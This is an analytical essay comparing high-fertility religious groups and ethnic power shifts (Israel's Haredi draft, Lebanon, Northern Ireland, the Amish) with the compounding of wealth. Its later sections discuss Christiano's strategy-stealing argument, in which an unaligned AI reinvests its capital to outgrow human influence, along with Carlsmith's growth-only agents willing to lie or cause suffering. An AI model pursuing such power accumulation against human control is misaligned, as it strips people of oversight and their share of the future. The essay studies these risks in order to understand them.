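After the October 2026 election, the main issue in the coalition talks between Gadi Eisenkot and United Torah Judaism was the military draft. By 3 December the two sides had reportedly agreed on a framework, according to The Times of Israel's *Yashar, UTJ reportedly reach draft exemption deal*. It would exempt full-time students without quotas or penalties, set enlistment targets for other Haredi men, and check more strictly who was actually studying.

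The targets resemble those in the bill that Eisenkot's allies had attacked a few months earlier. That bill called for 8,160 recruits in the first year and 8,500 in the fourth, then at least half of each year's graduates of Haredi schools. Half of today's yearly cohort is about 6,500 men, so the final target would be lower than the fourth-year target unless the cohort grows by about 30% by then. Graduates who have left Haredi society would also count towards the targets. If 10–15% of each cohort leave, they could supply 1,300 to 1,950 recruits a year even if no practising Haredi men enlisted.

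The party's rabbis still had to approve the framework. They had twice declined to approve a negotiated text, a source in the party told The Jerusalem Post (*Yashar, UTJ near coalition agreement as Naftali Bennett abandoned by B'Yachad*). One rabbinical negotiator withdrew because he expected the High Court to strike the law down, and an official of Shas, which was still allied with Netanyahu, predicted the same. If they are right, this will be the third exemption law the court has struck down.

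### Lebanon, Northern Ireland and the Amish

Lebanon tried to prevent conflict by fixing each group's share of power. Its last official census, in 1932 under French rule, counted slightly more Christians than Muslims and Druze combined. In 1943 Christian and Muslim leaders agreed, in the unwritten National Pact, that the president would be a Maronite Christian and the prime minister a Sunni Muslim. By custom, the speaker of parliament would be a Shia Muslim. Christians received six seats in parliament for every five that went to Muslims and Druze.

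Muslims then had larger families and Christians emigrated in greater numbers. By the 1970s most observers thought Muslims were a clear majority, but no government would hold a census that might prove it, and Muslim and left-wing parties demanded a larger share of power. The civil war that began in 1975 lasted 15 years and killed up to 150,000 people by common estimates. Population change was only one cause of the war. Palestinian armed groups had made Lebanon their base, and both Syria and Israel sent in troops. The peace agreement of 1989 divided parliament equally between Christians and Muslims and moved much of the president's power to the cabinet. Lebanon still has not held a census. If Christians are now about a third of citizens, as many estimates suggest, they have about twice as many seats per head as Muslims.

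Northern Ireland began with the opposite arrangement, in which the majority held nearly all the power. The border drawn when Ireland was partitioned in 1921 gave Protestants a majority of about two to one, and unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom, governed without a break until 1972. In Londonderry they drew the ward boundaries so that they held 12 of the council's 20 seats, though most voters were Catholic. Catholics were still only about 35% of Northern Ireland's population when the civil rights marches of the late 1960s turned into three decades of violence, which killed about 3,500 people.

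The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 made unionists and nationalists share the executive, with ministries allocated in proportion to each party's seats. It also settled in advance what would happen if the balance of the population changed. Northern Ireland stays in the United Kingdom until a majority votes to leave, and the British government must call a referendum if such a majority looks likely. The 2021 census recorded more people of Catholic than of Protestant background, and war did not return. In 2022 Sinn Féin, which wants a united Ireland, became the largest party. The main unionist party resisted by using a veto the agreement had given it, which kept the executive from sitting until February 2024. It gave the post-Brexit trade rules as its reason, and afterwards accepted office alongside a nationalist first minister.

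The Amish ask for less than the Haredim do. They are pacifists, and while the United States had a draft, most Amish men who were called up did civilian work instead, often in hospitals. This did not noticeably reduce the number of soldiers, and the country benefited from the work. Their other exemptions, including the one from high school that they won in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, also placed little burden on their neighbours, so few people have had a reason to fight them.

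The table compares each group's growth with that of everyone else in the same territory. The growth gap includes migration, and the recent Lebanese share is an estimate.

| Group | Earlier share | Recent share | Growth gap, points a year | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish in the United States | 0.007% (1900) | 0.12% (2026) | 2.3 | Court cases |
| Haredim in Israel | 2.6% (1948) | 12.9% (2025) | 2.2 | Court cases, protests, draft refusal |
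| Muslims and Druze in Lebanon | about 49% (1932) | about 67% | 0.8 | Civil war |
| Catholics in Northern Ireland | 33.5% (1926) | 45.7% (2021) | 0.5 | Three decades of violence, then power-sharing |

Of the four cases, the two fastest-growing groups have had the least violence. Four selected cases can't establish a general rule, but they are evidence against the idea that the growth gap alone determines the danger. A large gap barely changes a group's share of the population while the group is tiny. Haredim and Northern Irish Catholics both gained about 1.3 percentage points of population share per decade, with very different results.

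### Evidence from many countries

In 1958 the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that war between states is most likely when a dissatisfied rising power draws level with the dominant one, an idea that became known as power transition theory. Monica Duffy Toft (2007), in *Population Shifts and Civil War*, applied the theory to ethnic groups inside a country and compiled a dataset of changes in the groups' sizes to test it. In her version, births and migration replace economic growth as the cause of shifts in power.

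Tests of this kind have several data problems. Population figures are least reliable where groups dispute them, so only estimates exist for Lebanon in the years that matter most. Civil wars are rare, so there are few in which a group was also close to parity. War also kills and displaces people, so a population shift recorded around the start of a war may be its result rather than its cause. Finally, population figures do not show whether the growing group was excluded from government.

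José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol's *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars* (2005) measures the balance between groups at a given time with an index of polarization. For a country with two groups, the index equals 4 × s × (1 − s), where s is either group's share. It is 1 when the groups are equal and close to 0 when one is tiny. The paper found that between 1960 and 1999, civil war was more common in countries with higher polarization. The index is about 0.005 for the Amish and other Americans and 0.45 for the Haredim and other Israelis. If one group keeps growing faster than the other by a constant margin, its share rises fastest at one half, where the index is also highest.

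The index leaves out a lot. In Northern Ireland it was about 0.91 when the violence began and 0.99 in 2021, after more than two decades of peace. Political exclusion explains that case better. Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, recorded which ethnic groups had access to central government around the world from 1946 to 2005. Groups shut out of power were more likely to start an armed conflict, especially if they had recently lost it. This matters for both sides of a demographic shift, because a growing minority may be excluded from power and a shrinking majority may be about to lose it.

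### What makes a shift dangerous

A shrinking majority may fight early because it expects a worse bargain later. James Fearon set out this logic for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two groups divide 100 units of public goods in each of two periods, in proportion to their chances of winning a fight. The majority's chance is 80% in the first period and 40% in the second. If it waits, it gets 80 units and then 40, or 120 in all. If it fights in the first period, the winner takes all 200 units and the majority loses 10 units in the fighting, so it expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150.

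Even if the minority handed over everything in the first period, the majority would get only 140. A promise of more in the second period would avoid the fight, but by then the minority would be stronger and have no reason to keep its word. If the majority's chance fell only to 75%, waiting would bring 155 and fighting would make no sense. A trusted rule that guaranteed the majority 75 units in the second period would have the same effect.

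The speed of a demographic shift matters mostly because of what people expect to lose before they can adapt, and institutions can make a fast shift safer. Lebanon's settlement guaranteed the shrinking group's share of power but gave the growing group no lawful way to claim more, and it lost authority as the population moved further from the shares it had fixed. In Northern Ireland, the Good Friday Agreement lets seats and ministries follow votes while protecting whichever side is smaller. This design looks sturdier than Lebanon's, although its vetoes have repeatedly stopped the government from working, and it came only after 3,500 deaths.

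It also matters whether the two sides can split what they are arguing over. Money is easy to split, and so in theory is military service, through shorter terms, separate units or civilian work. The Israeli dispute is hard to settle because each side is defending a principle. A lawyer for a Haredi group told the High Court that enlisting is forbidden unless leading rabbis direct it, and the judges hold that the state may not enforce a duty on some citizens and excuse others. Targets and quotas set the number of recruits but don't address either principle, which helps explain why each compromise has met objections from rabbis, judges or both.

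The dispute over drafting the Haredim has probably stayed mostly peaceful because neither side yet faces permanent defeat. Projections put the Haredim well short of half of all Israelis in 2065, and other Israelis can still outvote them. The Haredim have so far kept most of their sons out of the army regardless of the court's rulings. But both conditions are weakening. By 2050 the army could be asking 60% of each year's potential recruits to do the work of all of them, and full enforcement of the court's rulings could affect nearly every Haredi family.

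A majority may also try to suppress a growing group. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson worried mainly that insular, fertile groups would win out, but he added that the dominant culture "may well seek to repress divergent insular fertile subcultures". He thought this would raise the risk of human extinction, because in his forecast these groups are the most likely to keep having enough children. His claim about extinction depends on his expectation that low birth rates will persist for centuries, but the repression he warned about has precedents.

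During the First World War the US Army imprisoned Hutterites who refused to serve, and two of them died. Most of their colonies moved to Canada. From 1947 the province of Alberta restricted how much land Hutterite colonies could buy and how close together they could be, largely because neighbouring farmers feared their expansion. The Hutterites kept growing, partly by founding colonies elsewhere, and the province repealed the law in 1973. Their birth rate did fall, but it fell outside Alberta too.

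Most Israelis see the draft as a duty that applies to everyone, while many Haredim see it as repression, an attempt to take their sons out of the community. Such pressure can also strengthen the group it targets. One Israel Democracy Institute commentary interpreted a mass Haredi demonstration in Jerusalem as an attempt to reunite a community whose identity was eroding as more of its members moved into Israeli society. If a harsher draft closed that community off again, retention might rise, as it did when Haredi society turned inward in the 1970s.

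## What does the demographic case teach about wealth and long-run influence?

Wealth compounds much as population does, so writers on the long-run future have asked whether a patient group could gain most of the world's wealth in the way the Haredim are gaining a larger share of Israel's population. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compared the two in a 2013 essay on why the future might be good. He thought that investors who save more than others end up with more of the wealth. People who care about the future may have more children as a way to influence it, and citizens who care about government a century from now will work toward that instead of trying to win today's contests. In each case, he thought, the people who look furthest ahead gain influence at the expense of the rest.

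### Christiano's case for patience

Christiano answers the fear that natural selection rewards selfishness until nobody cares about anyone else. He argues that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself must both survive, gather resources and defend them if they are to shape the future. If both plan well, they will act in much the same way for a very long time, so selection will not favour the selfish one.

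Christiano gave two reasons why history looks different. First, animals do not plan backwards from distant goals, so they evolved drives to eat, fight and breed instead. Second, people do plan, but they can only expand their influence through what he called "very lossy copies", children who grow up with values of their own. Organisations have the same problem, because a foundation must hire staff from the general population, and their views slowly move it back towards the average. Selection can act only on traits that one generation reliably passes to the next, and people have rarely passed on their plans for the distant future reliably.

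Christiano expected machine intelligence to remove this obstacle. If people could choose their successors' values directly, those who cared most about the future would put the most effort into creating successors. Preferences about the next few decades would gradually lose influence to preferences about the next thousand years. He concluded that "what natural selection selects for is patience," meaning the willingness to give up present consumption for later wealth or influence.

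He needed one more step to show that such a future would be good. He thought that people's wants, apart from their near-term ones, are close to the moral views they already state, and that people would disagree less about those views after reflection. He guessed that he would judge a future built on this mixture of views to be worse than one built on his own values by perhaps a factor of ten, and probably not by a factor of a thousand.

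The Amish and the Haredim support the first part of this argument better than its conclusion. They show that a small group can increase its share of the population for a century by steadily growing faster than the rest of the population. But few Amish couples have six children in order to influence the distant future. Selection favours growth whatever the motive, and long-range planning is only one route to it. A group that grows for other reasons need not hold the reflective, broadly shared values that Christiano hoped would accompany patience.

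### Who ends up with the capital?

Economists had studied a stricter version of the claim about investors long before Christiano. The mathematician Frank Ramsey ended a 1928 paper on saving by conjecturing that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for an economy where prices and incomes have become constant.

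Becker's model economy has a fixed number of households that live forever. Economists often interpret these households as family lines. They work, rent capital to firms, and consume or save what they earn, but they cannot borrow. Each household has its own constant rate of time preference, the percentage by which it values satisfaction a year from now less than the same satisfaction today. More patient households have lower rates.

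A household saves when capital earns more than its rate of time preference, and spends its savings when capital earns less. Suppose there are three households with rates of 2%, 3% and 5%. If capital earns 4% after wear and tear, the first two save. But with a fixed number of workers, each additional machine is less useful than the last, so the return falls as capital builds up. At 2.5%, only the most patient household is still saving. The return settles at 2%, where that household owns all the capital and keeps it constant, while the other two live on their wages.

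A smaller difference in patience only makes this take longer. Under a standard assumption about tastes, that each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, the wealth of a household that lives on capital alone grows each year by the return minus its rate of time preference. A household with a 2% rate of time preference therefore grows its wealth one percentage point faster than a household with a 3% rate, whatever the return. The odds formula for population shares then implies that a patient family that began with 1% of the wealth would own half of it after about 460 years.

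Becker's proof does not show that an economy starting from some other distribution will reach this state. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, review what happens when time in the model moves in separate steps, such as years. The impatient households must run out of capital again and again, but they may recover in between, and the economy can cycle or even behave chaotically. In one example, even the most patient household keeps running out. Mitra and Sorger prove that if time is continuous, as in Ramsey's original model, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time and the economy approaches Becker's constant state.

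The assumptions matter more than the treatment of time. In this model economy, people's patience never changes, nobody dies or divides an estate, and there are no taxes, wars or failed investments. In other models, people become less patient as they grow richer, so the wealthy eventually stop pulling further ahead and every household can keep some capital permanently. So far, real fortunes have behaved more like those in the second group of models.

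Owning all the capital would also bring a group only a minority of national income while workers are needed. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, capital has usually earned between 20% and 40% of national income in rich countries, and wages have made up the rest. Trammell and Patel were responding to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Tools lose value when there are too few workers to use them, so saving by the rich has tended to lower returns and raise wages.

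Machines that could do all the work would remove that check. Robots could build and run more robots, so returns would not have to fall as capital grew, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. Trammell and Patel conclude that the world would then belong to people who start rich, save most, invest for the best long-run growth and can commit their heirs to do the same. They explicitly disagree with Eric Kaufmann's book on religious groups, saying that the world would not go to those with the highest birth rates.

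A group can outgrow another in population without gaining a larger share of wealth. Suppose two groups of 100 people own equal amounts of capital, save the same share of their income and earn no wages. One group stays at 100 people while the other triples every generation. After three generations the second group has 2,700 members, but its total wealth still equals the first group's, so each member has a twenty-seventh as much as a member of the first.

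The result reverses if governments limit inequality. If everybody received the same income, the larger group would receive 96% of the total. Trammell and Patel accept this, and suggest that under a permanent cap on inequality, high-fertility groups might gain the most influence after all, even more directly than today. Whether the demographic forecast or the forecast about savers holds therefore depends on politics.

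Some economists doubt the starting point. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that it depends on the return on capital staying above depreciation plus the return savers require, however much capital has built up. In Becker's model, that condition fails once the most patient household has saved enough. Full automation might keep the condition true for a long time, but that is an assumption about technology, and savers' patience alone cannot make it hold.

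### Copying the AI's strategy

Christiano returned to the subject in 2019 with a narrower question about AI. If an unaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest, can humans expect to keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future?

An argument by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, suggests that they can. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and every group can do whatever the AI does, then none has an advantage, and by symmetry each should end up with about 1%. The argument depends on what Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption, that any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence has a counterpart that a similarly sized group of humans can use.

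The symmetry is exact only in a contest over a fixed total, and in most real contests the total can change. For example, one group can threaten to destroy what everybody wants. A small group can also benefit from public goods that others provide. The Haredi exemption from the draft is partly an example of this, because the army protects those who study as well as those who serve. An AI with 1% of the resources would gain as much as anyone from preventing a global disaster, but would have less reason to spend resources on it than whoever holds the other 99%.

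Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and two bear directly on the comparison with population. First, values drift over generations because people die and leave their resources to successors who want different things, while an AI might keep the same goals indefinitely. Second, people care about much besides long-run influence, such as comfort, their families and enjoying their lives, and spend most of their resources on those things.

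High-fertility groups illustrate the second failure, in which a strategy is open to everyone but requires people to give up more than most are willing to. Secular Israelis are physically able to match Haredi birth rates, and a government could urge them to, but they have two or three children because they also want careers, space and leisure. To copy the whole strategy, they would also have to adopt early marriage and separate schools, and by then they might no longer hold the values they were trying to preserve.

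### A single loss or a growth gap?

Christiano used numbers to illustrate how much humans lose by investing less than an AI. If the AI invests all of its 1% of resources, while humans invest only a tenth of their 99% and spend the rest on other things, humans have 9.9 units invested to the AI's one. The AI's share of invested resources is then 1/10.9, or about 9%, which Christiano rounded to 10%. He thought this one-time advantage left the basic situation unchanged, because the invested human resources would then grow as fast as the AI's.

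Demography suggests a more worrying reading, because the Haredi advantage in births recurs in every generation and the gains compound. Likewise, if humans went on spending nine-tenths of their income every year while the AI spent nothing, the AI's share would keep growing past 9%.

The table shows the AI's share of all capital, starting from 1%, if capital earns 5% a year. In the first case, the people who own a tenth of the capital humans hold reinvest all their income, and everyone else spends all of theirs. In the second, every human reinvests 10% of their income. In the third, every human reinvests 80%.

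| Years from the start | A patient tenth reinvests everything, others nothing | Everyone reinvests 10% | Everyone reinvests 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 8.7% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 8.7% | 47.6% | 2.7% |
| 200 | 9.2% | 98.8% | 6.9% |
| 500 | 9.2% | nearly 100% | 60.0% |

In the first two cases, humans as a whole begin by reinvesting a tenth of their income. When everyone reinvests 10%, human capital grows by 0.5% a year and the AI's by 5%, and this 4.5-point gap never closes. When a tenth of human capital belongs to people as patient as the AI, only the other humans fall behind. Their share shrinks towards zero, while the patient humans keep pace with the AI, whose share levels off at about 9%, as Christiano said. The thrifty society in the last column eventually does worse than the second case, because nobody in it saves as much as the AI does.

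The argument therefore depends on the assumption that some humans, with a fair share of the wealth, will invest as fully as the AI and keep doing so. To support this, Christiano proposed counting only people's long-run preferences, as if they were a separate investor with its own money. People spend the rest of their wealth on their impatient preferences, and that share no longer affects the outcome. In population terms, this is like a majority that contains a high-fertility group of its own.

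The patient humans have to be almost perfectly patient to keep their lead. If they start with 9.9 units of capital to the AI's 1 and lose 1% a year to spending, the AI catches up in about 230 years. If they instead lost 10% once in each 30-year generation, it would catch up in about 650 years. The two failures combine because even if a family reinvested everything for a century, drift in its values would eventually produce heirs who prefer to spend.

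In a 2026 conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel asked why "greedy titans of industry" who want only to accumulate would not come to own most of the economy. Trammell answered that such people have existed and still do, but that "dissipation shocks" have broken up their fortunes, as when children squandered them or foundations gave them away. Imas thought most rich people eventually feel they have enough and start seeking admiration, often by paying for things like libraries. He conceded that a few exceptions might be sufficient for the outcome Patel described if wealth became very concentrated.

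Several changes could make those shocks rarer. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to use trusts that stop heirs from spending, and Trammell pointed out that people who lived for centuries would have no need to hand anything on. American law requires many foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. Trammell and Patel expect this rule to matter little if returns become very high, because the foundations would still grow quickly. But whatever the return, a foundation that pays out 5% a year grows about five percentage points a year more slowly than the wealth of an equally skilled investor who pays out nothing, so its share of their combined wealth falls. A lead of 9.9 to 1 would disappear in about 46 years.

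Higher returns speed up this process. If automation raised the return on capital to 30% a year and humans still reinvested a tenth of their income, the growth gap would be 27 points, and the AI would go from 1% to half of all capital in less than 20 years.

Christiano's one-time loss isn't small either. A reader of the 2019 essay pointed out that people might decide, after reflection, that they should have cared much more about the long run. They would then regret even a single loss, because they could not undo it.

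### From births to capital

Each part of the demographic account has a rough counterpart in the growth of wealth.

| In a population | In the growth of wealth | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Births | Share of income that owners reinvest | Returns on capital could be far higher than any rate of population growth |
| Retention | Capital stays with owners who hold the same values | An AI might preserve its goals more exactly than parents can |
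| Leaving | Redistribution, gifts and heirs who spend | Leavers choose to go, while capital moves only if an owner or a state moves it |
| Limits on land | Limits on energy, materials and space | Savers can keep gaining share after growth has stopped |
| Reaction of the majority, such as a draft or cuts in benefits | Taxes on savers and rules that make them spend | Capital can move abroad more easily than families can |

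Redistribution is the closest match. A tax on savers' capital that goes to everyone else puts a ceiling on their share of wealth, as leaving does for a high-fertility group's share of the population. If the government takes a fixed percentage of the savers' capital each year, their share stops rising at

ceiling share = 1 − (tax rate / growth gap)

With a growth gap of 4.5 points, a yearly tax of 1% would hold the savers to 78% of all capital, and a tax of 2% would hold them to 56%. A tax of 4.5% would stop their share from growing. If the gap were 27 points, a 1% tax would let them reach 96%, so a tax that works in a slow-growing economy could be far too low in a fast-growing one. The formula also assumes that the savers actually pay the tax and that the recipients save no more than before.

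The second assumption may be hard to satisfy. Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, but they expect countries to undercut each other's tax rates. An owner can escape a tax by putting new investment abroad and letting the old factory wear out, which takes less time when capital grows quickly. Trammell and Patel suggest a worldwide agreement, and a rule that people must spend a minimum share of their wealth. Such a rule would be like telling a group to have fewer children, but it would probably meet less resistance, because a saver who has to spend more loses less than a couple who may not have the family they want.

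Physical limits do less than one might hope to stop one group's share from growing. Scarce farmland pushed the Amish into workshops and new settlements but did not stop their growth. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive around 5% of income today. They expect this share to rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. Owning land and energy would then matter more than owning machines, but savers can buy land and energy too. In Becker's economy, output does not grow in the long run, and the most patient household still ends up owning all the capital.

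### Where the comparison fails

Children are imperfect copies of their parents, even when they stay in the group. Software is easier to copy, so an AI could run many copies of itself with the same goals, and might be able to commit them to a plan in a way no parent can. But an AI that trained a more capable successor would face its own version of the alignment problem, because the successor might have different goals.

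The people who leave these groups and rejoin the majority may have no counterpart either. An AI that never spent or lost its capital would have the equivalent of 100% retention, and its share would have no ceiling below 100%. Resources could even flow the other way. Christiano worried that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay expected something similar on a larger scale, predicting that AIs would come to own the capital themselves because they would understand new kinds of investment before humans did. On that view, the heirs of today's rich would lose out along with everybody else.

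Demographic change takes generations, which gives other people time to respond. The number of Israeli yeshiva students excused from the army took half a century to grow 75-fold. Capital growing at 30% a year would multiply as much in about 15 years, which is less time than Israel has spent trying and failing to pass a lasting law on the exemption. The institutions that keep such shifts peaceful would have far less time to adjust.

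Numbers and wealth also bring different kinds of influence. A Haredi child becomes a voter at 18, and other Israelis cannot legally prevent it. A machine or a fortune gets no vote, so in a democracy the majority can still tax it. Trammell and Patel think the majority could keep this power after human work has lost its value, because ordinary people would still have some ability to disrupt society, with biological weapons as an extreme example. One reader was unconvinced, since a virus would endanger other people more than it would endanger a state that ran mostly on machines. The argument is also weak because a state that feared its citizens for this reason would have a motive to control them more tightly.

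Finally, a person may not regard every change in values as a loss. Suppose that in each generation, 10% of the resources still devoted to today's values pass to people who hold different ones, and none return. After ten generations, only 35% would still serve the original values, even without AI. Christiano does not regard the other 65% as lost. In the 2013 essay, he expected human values to converge to a fair degree when people reflect on them. He was more willing to accept values that depend on being human than those that depend on accidents of his own childhood, and he felt obliged to support the values of people who would support his.

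He does not extend this acceptance to an AI that acquired its goals by mistake. The reasons for accepting change among descendants rely on shared biology and upbringing, and on the hope that people who reflect would reach similar conclusions. An imperfectly trained AI might share none of this. Someone who cares only that today's particular beliefs survive, as many Amish and Haredi parents do, would see less difference between such an AI and descendants whose values change, because they already count a grandchild who leaves the faith as a loss.

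### Would patient people be the ones who win?

A critic who took up the question of whether to expect a good future, as a 2024 fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, put Christiano's argument into a mathematical model. The critic used the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to follow the shares of competing types:

change in a group's share = its share × (its growth rate − the average growth rate)

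For two groups, the same equation describes the Haredi and non-Haredi shares of Israel's population. "Growth" in the model includes conversion as well as births, so it can be fast. The critic assumed that people who care about the long run and broadly share Christiano's values start at 1% of the population, and that everyone else grows at a rate of 1 per step. If the patient group grows at 1.5, it reaches 10% of the population in about five steps and 60% in about ten. For a rate of 1.1, the critic reported that the group reaches 5% after seven steps, but by the equation it takes about 17, so small advantages take longer to matter than the essay implies.

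The next simulation adds a rival group that cares just as much about the future but has fanatical aims. It starts at 0.2% of the population and grows at 1.8. The group Christiano would favour rises to just over 20% and then declines. By then, after about eight steps, the fanatics make up half of the population, and their share keeps growing. The critic's examples of fanaticism include Nazism and Maoism, which spread quickly in times of fear and crisis.

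Patience alone does not distinguish these groups, so Christiano's conclusion depends on which kind of patient people grow faster. The critic also ran a case that favours Christiano. Ten fanatical groups take turns growing at a rate of 2 and shrink relative to everyone else at 0.8 the rest of the time, so each averages 0.92. The steady group, at 1.5, overtakes them all, although at every step some fanatical group is growing faster.

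The same logic applies to investors. A gamble that doubles your money or loses 60% of it, with equal probability, gains 20% on average. But one win and one loss leave you with 80% of what you started with, so someone who stakes everything on it year after year will almost certainly be ruined. Trammell and Patel therefore expect wealth to end up with investors who follow something close to the Kelly rule, which sets the size of each bet to maximise long-run growth.

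The critic adds that influence per person may differ between groups. Careful people may make better decisions and find allies more easily. But they may also hesitate to take drastic steps because they know how badly such steps can go, while fanatics seize power readily. People with short horizons can also change the distant future by shaping institutions for their own immediate benefit. The critic concludes that nobody has a principled way to estimate the probability of a good future.

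The critic's argument is a persuasive reply to Christiano's confidence, but the simulations show little because the critic chose the growth rates that produce each outcome. Evidence has to come from real groups, and their history makes it hard to predict a winner. French Canadians, Mormons and Israeli Muslims all had high birth rates that seemed likely to last but then fell. If growth rates change that often, neither Christiano's patient altruists nor the fanatics can count on a constant advantage.

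### When growth is the goal

In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set aside the difficulty of building AI that does what people want. He thought good values might still lose even if everyone had capable AI systems faithful to their own values.

Carlsmith separated two dangers that people often confuse. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off, as in an arms race that both sides would rather avoid. The remedy is an agreement that all the parties want, though it may be hard to reach. In the second, some values are better suited to winning. An agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to create happiness can follow the same plan until the end, because each needs resources first. But an agent that wants only to expand and consume as fast as possible, which Carlsmith compared to a locust, might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the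 next one 1% sooner. An agent with any other use for the galaxy would not, and so would arrive later. No agreement can help, because the locust-like agent has nothing to gain by slowing down.

He suggested other advantages of the same type. An agent willing to lie or cause suffering has more options than one that refuses. An agent that doesn't mind if its successors have different values can avoid spending resources on controlling them. Humans who want to protect their fragile bodies have a weakness that machines lack.

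The demographic case contains a mild version of this. Matching the Haredi birth rate would mean giving up a great deal for a couple who want two children, but much less for a couple who see each child as a blessing, because the growth is part of what they want. The resemblance is limited, though. Amish and Haredi numbers grow because families value faith, learning, community and their children's welfare, whereas Carlsmith's imagined agents value nothing besides growth that could persuade them to stop.

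How likely such agents are to win depends partly on whether a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, which nobody knows yet. If it is, slower agents could keep what they reach first. One reader of the talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage at about 80%. On that estimate, Carlsmith's fear would be a serious risk but not the expected outcome. Carlsmith thought that a world of pure competition might retain some of what people value, since agents that build spaceships would have to be intelligent and might well be conscious.

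He tentatively proposes preventing such value systems from arising or becoming powerful, though he finds this almost as frightening as the problem. A government able to do that would have to watch everyone, might suppress harmless differences, and could freeze the world in whatever state it had reached. Majorities have gone too far against much less dangerous groups, as Alberta did when it limited the land Hutterites could buy.

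An alternative is to bargain, as the Amish did over their exemptions and the Haredi parties still do over the draft. Neighbours can bargain with a growing group that wants things besides growth, because they have something to offer it. Carlsmith's locust-like agents would want only growth, so people would have to decide whether to permit them before they became strong.
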